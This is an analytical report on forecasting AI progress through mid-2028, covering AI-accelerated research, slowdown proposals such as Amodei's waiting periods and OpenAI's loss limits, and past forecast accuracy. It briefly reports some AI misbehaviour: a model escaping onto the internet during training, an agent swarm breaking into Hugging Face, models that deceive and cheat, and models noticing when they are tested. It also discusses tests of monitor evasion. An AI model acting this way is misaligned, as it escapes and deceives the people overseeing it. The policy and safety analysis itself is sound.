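U is the increase in a researcher's total output, M is the increase in code, and b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and b at one half, U is about 2.8. This estimate assumes that AI does nothing for the other half of the job, which biases it downwards. It also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which biases it upwards. In the 2025 experiment, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they had AI. If that applies at Anthropic, code output rose about 4.4-fold rather than 8-fold, and U falls to about two.

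When a company's researchers produce 2.8 times as much, its models improve less than 2.8 times as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Faster research produces better training methods, but training compute keeps growing at its usual rate. If methods normally supply two-thirds of progress, doubling the overall rate of progress requires methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, because (2 − 1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three for this multiple. (Ajeya Cotra is also at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

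Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate at which a company finds new methods rises with the square root of its researchers' speed. To improve methods two to three times as fast, its researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times for late 2026, because a company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster.

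Cotra points out that ten is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, but the polls are weak evidence, so the agreement means little. Kwa's figure of 2.8 is more informative and doesn't fit a doubling. In Cotra's model, it makes methods improve about 1.7 times as fast and total progress about 1.45 times as fast. That is near the estimates that allow for a jump, and near dprkay's guess for most of 2026. However, Kwa's figure covers only help with coding up to the spring, before the strongest of the unreleased models existed. A speed-up from AI of about 1.5 by mid-2026, rising towards two by the autumn, would fit most of these numbers.

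### When faster research feeds on itself

Better models speed up AI research, which produces better models. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Let g be the factor by which one doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the speed of research, and d the factor by which it raises the work needed for the next doubling. The next doubling then takes d/g times as long as the last. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before if g is larger than d, and more time if g is smaller, even though the models doing the research keep getting better.

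At the sixfold yearly gain from the earlier example, efficiency doubles every 4.6 months, which gives 3.9 doublings in 18 months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is 1.5 and the first doubling still takes 4.6 months. If g is 1.8, the next doublings take 3.9 months, 3.2, 2.7 and so on, and nearly six fit into 18 months in total. If g is 1.2, the next two take 5.8 and 7.3 months, and three fit in total. A modest difference in g can therefore change a rapid acceleration into a slowdown, and nobody has measured g well.

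Hiring people and buying chips also contribute to g, so AI doesn't have to supply all of it. That is how companies kept progress steady for years while ideas got harder to find. Kwa estimates that tripling a company's compute every year raises its research input about 1.6-fold a year even if nothing else changes. But a company that finds ideas twice as fast also uses them up twice as fast, while its hiring continues much as before. AI's contribution then has to keep growing to hold the new pace. If it stopped growing at its late-2026 level, the pace would probably drift back down. Cotra expects it to keep growing, and warns that the acceleration could compound very quickly. Whether it does keep growing is the main uncertainty in whether Anthropic's models will improve as much in the next 18 months as in the last 18.

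Work that AI can't speed up sets a separate limit. Suppose a share s of the work that goes into an advance, measured by the time it used to take, still takes as long as ever, and AI makes the rest x times as fast. The total speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/x)

The total speed-up cannot exceed 1/s, however large x becomes. Waiting for a training run to finish is the obvious example of time that AI's help does not shorten. If such waiting made up a quarter of the time and AI made everything else 12 times as fast, the total speed-up would be 3.2. Making everything else infinitely fast would raise it only to 4.

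The limit is a stronger argument against runaway growth than against the next 18 months matching the last 18. An average of 1.7 times the old pace is impossible only if more than 59% of the work cannot be sped up. For a company already moving at 1.9 times its old pace because of AI, that share must be no more than about 53%. The share, s, can also fall. A model that chooses better experiments reduces the number of runs people have to wait for, even if each run takes as long as before.

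Kwa's code figures are another reason to doubt that the bottlenecks are very rigid. If code and other research work were useful only in fixed proportions, and each had taken half of researchers' time, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled the amount of code, but Anthropic's rose eightfold. Some of the extra code is probably of little use, but a great deal of it would have to be wasted to explain the whole difference.

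METR found no evidence that limits in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The forecast also ends in autumn 2027, well before June 2028.

Money may become a limit before any of these. According to dprkay's reading of an OpenAI graph, the company's researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use doubled their use in about five weeks last summer, to $7,500 a day. That is about $1.9 million per person in a working year. If the graph uses retail prices, the true cost to OpenAI may be a tenth of this, but even then the company could afford only a few more doublings. Falling prices can help, but hardly enough to sustain a doubling every five weeks.

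### How much research AI can do by itself

A company's pace of progress doesn't show which parts of research AI can do without people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helps them work faster. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could do so soon.

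In an April document on Claude Mythos Preview that Kwa quotes, Anthropic said the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. Fast engineering can partly make up for weak judgment because it makes ideas quick to try. Rodriguez reports that one Anthropic researcher said the company had found very promising directions entirely because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. But people still supplied the ideas, and the approach works best where a quick experiment can separate good ideas from bad ones.

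Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that AI is better at carrying out research than at deciding what to study. When METR had models design new evaluations, the models improved over a year but produced nothing that METR's researchers considered useful. On OpenAI's own short research tasks, agents still failed more than half the time in October. These results are too few to show how quickly the gap is closing.

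Full automation by June 2028 would require AI to take over those decisions as well. The companies consider this possible. OpenAI describes its progress as strong and aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express reports. Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data on Claude's share of internal research and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027. But the first quarter of the work was probably the easiest to hand over, and the last quarter is likely to include deciding what to pursue and whether to believe the answer, which are hard to train for. Full automation by June 2028 is therefore a serious possibility, but one extrapolated trend is not enough to make it the most likely outcome.

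Language models could improve as much in the next 18 months as in the last 18 without AI fully automating the research. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while people still supervised the research and made the most important contributions. If people did only a tenth of the work and AI did the rest almost instantly, the work as a whole could still go up to ten times as fast.

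## Attempts to slow development on purpose

Developers decide when to start a training run, which models to use for research and what to release, so the pace of progress depends partly on their choices. Anyone forecasting the next 18 months therefore has to state how much restraint they assume.

Extending the trend of the last 18 months already assumes some deliberate slowing. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model got onto the internet during training through a fault in the network filters. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from February to June. Deliberate slowing would pull progress below the trend only if it went beyond this level.

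### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued on 12 September that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next AI, which had sped up progress since about the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents in a security test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet.

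He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states. Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay, Google's Demis Hassabis endorsed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. METR found weeks after the essay that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, though a change of policy would hardly show up in finished models that soon.

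The second essay contained actual steps. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing:

- It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No incident prompted this, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.
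- It had paused general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. These moves could slow the company for longer than the delay does if AI can't yet take over the work these employees left.

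Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-sale filing of 26 October. The filing is some evidence that the delay is real, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. It also means that part of the announcement was already public.

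### How much time the steps buy

Six weeks is just under 8% of the next 18 months. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and then continued at 1.9 times its old pace, it would gain about 32 months of old-pace progress by June 2028, compared with about 31 in the last 18 months. A complete standstill of that length would therefore use up most of the company's margin, but it wouldn't prevent the company from matching its progress over the last 18 months.

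The real effect is probably far smaller, because researchers can keep testing ideas at a smaller scale and use the results in the big run when it starts. The January model should therefore be better than the November one would have been, and Amodei concedes that this work will make up part of the lost time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

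He still calls six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgments can be right, since six weeks is a large part of a commercial lead but a tiny part of the time it takes to develop a new capability.

The 14-day wait works differently, because it recurs with each frontier model. During the wait, researchers have to use the previous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI's help doubles the speed of research every year and that researchers' tools are always 14 days behind the best available. Research would then run about 3% slower than it could, or 13% slower with a 75-day wait. If research speed doubled every four months instead, the same waits would slow it by about 8% and 35%. The faster AI speeds up its own improvement, the more the rule slows research, which is why Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear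 reactor.

Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that an agency could lengthen.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic's slack of about 10% amounts to just under two months, so the longer wait could leave progress over the next 18 months slightly short of the last 18. But Lifland calls the assumptions behind the second row generous. They are that the rule starts in January 2027, which is hardly possible for a law, and that it covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

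### A shared limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that OpenAI and its rivals agree on a level of pretraining loss, combined with other measurements, and not train past it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's main monitoring method, which is reading the reasoning a model writes out.

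Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this part of a broader plan in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They want to limit how far superintelligence can surpass people, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Infobae notes that the plan has no number, deadline or referee.

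If companies agreed not to let loss fall below 0.70, the level at which Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities to start appearing, and kept to that limit until June 2028, OpenAI's loss could fall by only 0.032 from its November level. That is less than a quarter of its fall in the last 18 months.

Developers could comply with a loss limit and still raise capability a good deal through reinforcement learning. Such a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's reply for Anthropic that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. If Ivanov's estimate for open models applies to the leading companies, even a complete freeze on base models would leave about half of the usual rise on Epoch AI's index.

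凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports two further objections from Kaplan. First, a developer could adjust training to make the measured loss look worse without weakening the model, and this would cost almost nothing. Second, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that badly designed practice environments contributed to some recent incidents.

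IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports that Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 on automated tests for misaligned behaviour and its much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. A rule that led companies to train smaller base models harder might therefore make those models less safe. The evidence is weak, though, because models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them.

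Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but wants to combine them with other measures: a capability index for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research. Outside auditors would check the results, and companies would observe a waiting period. A developer couldn't avoid an index limit by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But index scores and estimates of the speed-up are both so uncertain that companies near a limit could easily dispute whether they had exceeded it.

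Limits on computation are easier to define, but they become less effective as methods improve. McCandlish says that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses some strong models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, then in about 15 months a run of 10²⁵ operations will achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. Lifland would rather cap all the computation a company uses for AI research. This cap looks like the hardest of these limits to evade by shifting effort, because it would cover experiments and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

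### Competition, antitrust law and China

A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real disadvantage to competitors, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards. Google has not announced a slowdown. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

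OpenAI's financial commitments also leave it little room for a long pause. Infobae, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November, almost unchanged since September and nearly 20% below target. Four of its computing contracts commit it to about $710 billion over several years. OpenAI did not confirm the revenue figure.

If all the leading companies slowed down together, none would fall behind the others, but the legal risk falls mainly on this kind of slowdown, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed on a slowdown that would restrict improvements to the products. Four days later OpenAI and Anthropic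 both launched cheaper models, which suggests that they were still competing. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

Competition with China limits even a lawful joint slowdown. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, and he puts that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. A slowdown that used all of it would still last a third to two-thirds of the next 18 months, far longer than any a company has announced. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that Washington would ever agree to give up its lead. She asked people there how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

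### What binds now and what is only proposed

No US federal law or agreement between companies limited the pace of AI research in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Would it slow research directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | In effect; Anthropic decides when it ends | Slightly |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | In effect as an experiment | Slightly |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | In effect; Anthropic decides when it ends | No |
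| Outside evaluators inside companies | Voluntary at Anthropic and OpenAI | No |
| California's SB 53 | Law | No; it covers safety disclosure |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Signed, with no common risk limits | No |
| Federal 60-to-90-day wait | Proposed by Amodei | Yes |
| Shared limits on pretraining loss | Proposed by OpenAI, without a number | Partly |
| US ban on superintelligence | Bill introduced, not passed | Yes |

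Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, and Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by again calling for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A forecast should account for the small chance that a strict version passes early in 2027 and the government enforces it, which would make progress very unlikely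 to match that of the last 18 months.

The voluntary measures have weak enforcement. Amodei likens embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, which evaluators can't do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that companies are not giving evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

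### The arguments over slowing down

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and would give the public time to debate how society should use AI.

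Lifland thinks developers need many years, not one or two, to learn how to make superintelligence safe. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he trusts the company to notice.

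Delay also means more deaths if AI speeds up medicine. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, makes this point himself. A six-week delay would do little harm of this kind and a ten-year delay could do a great deal, so this is a much stronger objection to Lifland's plan than to Anthropic's.

Other critics worry about who would hold the power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei gives regulators a kill switch without saying how to keep them honest, and that leading companies would write rules to shut out competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument about AI is public. Regulatory capture is a real danger with detailed licensing rules, but a smaller one with a waiting period that applies only to the most capable models, because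 the leading companies would bear most of the burden.

### Slower releases and slower research

A pause in releases keeps new models from the public but doesn't necessarily stop a company from developing them. It may even free some chips for research, though it also loses the company revenue that would have paid for more chips. In November, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 6.9 points higher on the company's own index than Fable 5.2, its best released model. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year, that gap equals about 12 weeks of progress.

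If the usual gap between finishing a model and releasing it grew by three months before June 2028, public models would gain only about 15 months' worth of internal progress in the next 18 months. Scores on a public index could then rise less than in the last 18 months even if the companies' best models had improved as much as before. Conversely, if Anthropic lifted its pause just before June 2028 and released several generations at once, the public score would jump, even if research had been slowing for months.

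## What forecasters expect and how earlier forecasts turned out

People forecast AI progress by extending a trend, modelling what drives progress, or asking those who follow the field. Most forecasts for 2026 were too low, a few by years' worth of progress, while several for 2025 were too high. Forecasters have since raised their expectations a lot, and it isn't obvious that the new forecasts are about right.

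### Extending a trend

Forecasters can extend a past trend without a theory of why models improve, but their choice of starting date can change the forecast by years. According to *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, models will manage month-long software tasks (167 working hours) by the end of 2029 if the time horizon doubles every seven months, the average rate since 2019. If it doubles every four months, the rate since 2024, they will manage them by the end of 2027.

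The two dates are closer together now. If METR's January trend held through 2026, the horizon was about 36 hours in December, which is 2.2 doublings short of 167 hours. It would reach 167 hours around September 2027 at the recent rate and around March 2028 at the six-year rate. By June 2028, the horizon would be about 650 hours at the recent rate and about 210 hours at the six-year rate.

A forecaster who extends the pace of the last 18 months is assuming that the next 18 will match them. Extending the six-year pace instead gives 2.6 doublings over the next 18 months, about 61% of the 4.2 in the last 18. A forecaster needs a reason from outside the trend to choose one pace over the other, such as a view on whether the causes of the recent pace will last.

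Averaging the older trend with the faster one that began in 2024 underestimated progress in 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says his early forecasts often fell about halfway between the two. They were too slow because the faster trend continued. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%. It is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, since each roughly doubles the odds of success.

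Extrapolation fails when whatever drives the trend changes. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the trend lines much past one month of work, because AI would by then be speeding up its own development and growth in computing power might slow around 2030.

### Modelling the inputs and the feedback

Some forecasters model the inputs and feedback that drive the trend, then use that model to extend it. The best-known model of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario. It starts from growth in computing power and research labour, estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires, and accounts for better AI systems speeding up research on their successors. The group runs the simulation many times with different assumptions to get a probability for each date.

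The requirement is the hardest part to set. One of the group's milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group first tied this milestone to METR's time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the weaknesses of that approach huge, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

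They now prefer to start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

u = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, t is the number of months from now and d is the doubling time in months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes engineers three times as fast today, that an Automated Coder would make them 33 times as fast, and that d is six. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 2 to 32, which is four doublings, or 24 months. If the Automated Coder required an uplift of 65 instead, it would arrive only six months later. With the threshold still at 33 but d at four, it would arrive in 16 months, eight months earlier. The forecast date is therefore less sensitive to the threshold than to the growth rate, and the evidence for the growth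 rate comes largely from engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

AI soon appeared to be speeding up progress more than the model had expected. In August 2026 the model's most aggressive version, which uses the assumptions of the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings at Anthropic imply a 1.7-fold speedup.

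The group then kept only the simulated futures that contained a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. In these, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's researchers is February 2027. That date deserves little weight because such futures were rare, and in a typical one AI already matched a median researcher's judgment by September 2026, which fits poorly with what Anthropic's staff told METR that autumn. The date moves later if the futures must also contain a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. If Anthropic's speed-up was at the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24-fold.

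### Asking people

A forecasting survey needs a clear question and a rule for settling the answer, and it produces a median forecast and a spread. Surveys can cover subjects that have no past trend to extend. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects such forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that the panel sometimes repeats an earlier question, which shows how opinion has changed.

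Experts don't necessarily put much work into their forecasts. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, describes his own forecasts there as rushed. In a separate survey about AI in 2025, the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. Some expected the test to be hard and had not extended the benchmark's existing trend. Many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores. The same survey's median forecasts were about right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering.

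### How the dated forecasts turned out

Most of the outcomes in the table come from Todd. The SWE-bench Verified score comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). The two Epoch AI predictions are part of its early-2025 forecast that progress was about to speed up.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 | More than 25 years too slow |
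| Epoch AI, early 2025 | FrontierMath: 75% by end of 2025 | 40% | Too fast |
| Epoch AI, early 2025 | SWE-bench Verified: 90% by end of 2025 | 81% | Too fast |
| Todd, on LEAP | FrontierMath: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Far too slow |
| Todd, on LEAP | LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming): 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | More than a year too slow |
| Most LEAP forecasters | 80% time horizon: 3 hours by end of 2026 | April 2026 | About eight months too slow |
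| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic revenue: $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | At least five months too slow |

Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answer. Todd's forecasts for both were more optimistic than most of the panel's but still far too low. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard exercises with known answers and making new discoveries. Errors can also change direction quickly. Epoch AI's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was nearly twice the actual score, but nine months later the best score was well above that forecast.

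The 2025 forecasts were too high on ordinary software benchmarks. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, which was less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the error, since OpenAI's auditors later found many broken problems in it.

Epoch AI, by contrast, underestimated agents. It expected them to stay unimpressive through 2025, and thought that even with two more years they would probably not be able to stay coherent over long tasks. It predicted, for example, that at the end of 2025 AI would still be unable to write a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run, for a language as complex as Rust. Within weeks of that date, agents had written one for C, a simpler language. Epoch AI was right that progress would speed up overall, but its main reason was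 that companies were about to train models with ten times as much computation. A year later, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that nobody had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which came out at about the time of the forecast.

A much more recent forecast also soon looked too low. In January 2026, the best measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra rounded this up to a median forecast of 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this forecast was much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, and she now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

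METR's two trend estimates imply about 36 or 64 hours for December. If those trends hold, Cotra's January median was too low by two and a half to five months of progress, a modest error for a forecast made in such a fast year. Her revised figure of 100 hours would be too high by about as much, so she had good reason to revise but may have overcorrected. She also doubts that the question will stay meaningful, because a project that takes one person a year is usually a collection of shorter tasks. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete much longer projects by dividing them up.

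### AI 2027 and the sceptics

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. Its authors thought progress would probably be slower than this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". Kokotajlo, one of the authors, considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median was 2028, meaning he thought an earlier or later arrival equally likely. Prediction markets on artificial general intelligence (AGI) at around that time also had 2027 as the most likely year, but their median was 2031.

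In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to 75%. Revenue was slightly ahead. AI's speed-up of research was behind, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of it for early 2025. Nine months later, after METR's report, the same group put that speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. This reversal means the speed-up is either changing very fast or very hard to measure, and probably both.

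The group's dates moved back and forth. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. At about that time, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* quoted Kokotajlo giving "around 2030". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April his median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the group settled on 2027 for a more demanding milestone.

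Sceptics' forecasts have a mixed record too. A widely discussed LessWrong essay from early 2025 argued that no known method would lead to AGI and that it would probably not arrive before 2030. Several commenters gave this view a 60% to 80% chance of being right. The author expected reinforcement learning to help little outside work that is easy to check, and expected each steep increase in computation to only slightly extend the length of tasks that agents could manage.

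Time horizons have since grown at least eightfold, so agents improved much more than the essay implied. But developers used enormously more computation on reinforcement learning, and the author may have estimated the cost correctly while misjudging whether companies would pay it. METR's tests of judgment found that the gap between easy-to-check work and other work remains. The essay also allowed for large surprises if AI solved mathematics, which it has since come close to doing.

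In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the related argument that a model close to human-like learning wouldn't need the practice environments that companies were paying experts to build for browsers, spreadsheets and other tools. He argued that people are valuable at work because they pick up each employer's particular tasks without special training. He expected AGI, meaning AI that could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, in 10 to 20 years. He expected models to be bringing in hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, but not to have automated all knowledge work.

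Revenue is already well ahead of that forecast. The broader claim, that models impress people on the optimists' schedule but become useful on the sceptics', has held up better. Patel has since changed his mind about the date, and The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes his newer forecast that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

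### Company leaders and the wider economy

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one hit among five bold public forecasts due by September. The four misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Todd, by contrast, thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually came in six to 18 months.

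Both can be right, because the ledger is a deliberate selection of the loudest claims, and it counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a miss, just like one that never comes true. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) records his reply that this did happen at Anthropic, though not yet everywhere. His forecast was wrong for the whole industry but quite accurate for one company. That suggests treating leaders' dates for the next 18 months as early estimates for their own companies.

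Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. So someone's accuracy in forecasting test scores is a poor reason to trust their forecast about jobs.

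### Do past underestimates justify higher forecasts now?

The errors in forecasts for 2026 arose because many forecasters expected progress to slow towards its earlier pace, and it didn't. Anyone who still expects that slowdown should have a specific reason.

Raising forecasts further, above the recent trend, is harder to justify because the seven misses are not independent of each other. Faster progress on work that a program can check would by itself have raised scores in mathematics, contest programming and software, and probably revenue as well. If the misses share that cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

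Forecasters have also already corrected their errors. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. Suppose someone expected the time horizon to double three times over the last 18 months, and it doubled 4.2 times, 40% more than expected. If they now forecast 4.2 doublings for the next 18 months, based on the measured pace, they have fully corrected for the miss. Adding another 40%, for 5.9 doublings, would mean forecasting a new acceleration, and the old miss is no evidence for one.

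Recent corrections to forecasts have a poor record. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of early automation because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress, but in 2026 the group's blog moved the other way. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its dates back, then brought them forward again in response to developments in 2026. The forecasters were responding to real evidence, but each time they let a few months of news move a forecast by years.

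The case for forecasting above-trend progress is strongest in mathematics and similar fields, where even optimistic forecasts were too low and surprising results continued into the autumn. Cautious forecasts were right about the economy, so the case is weakest there.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Forecasters use "AGI" and "superintelligence" for different things, so the table gives each milestone in words.

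| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI | Likely during 2027, without a substantial slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown |
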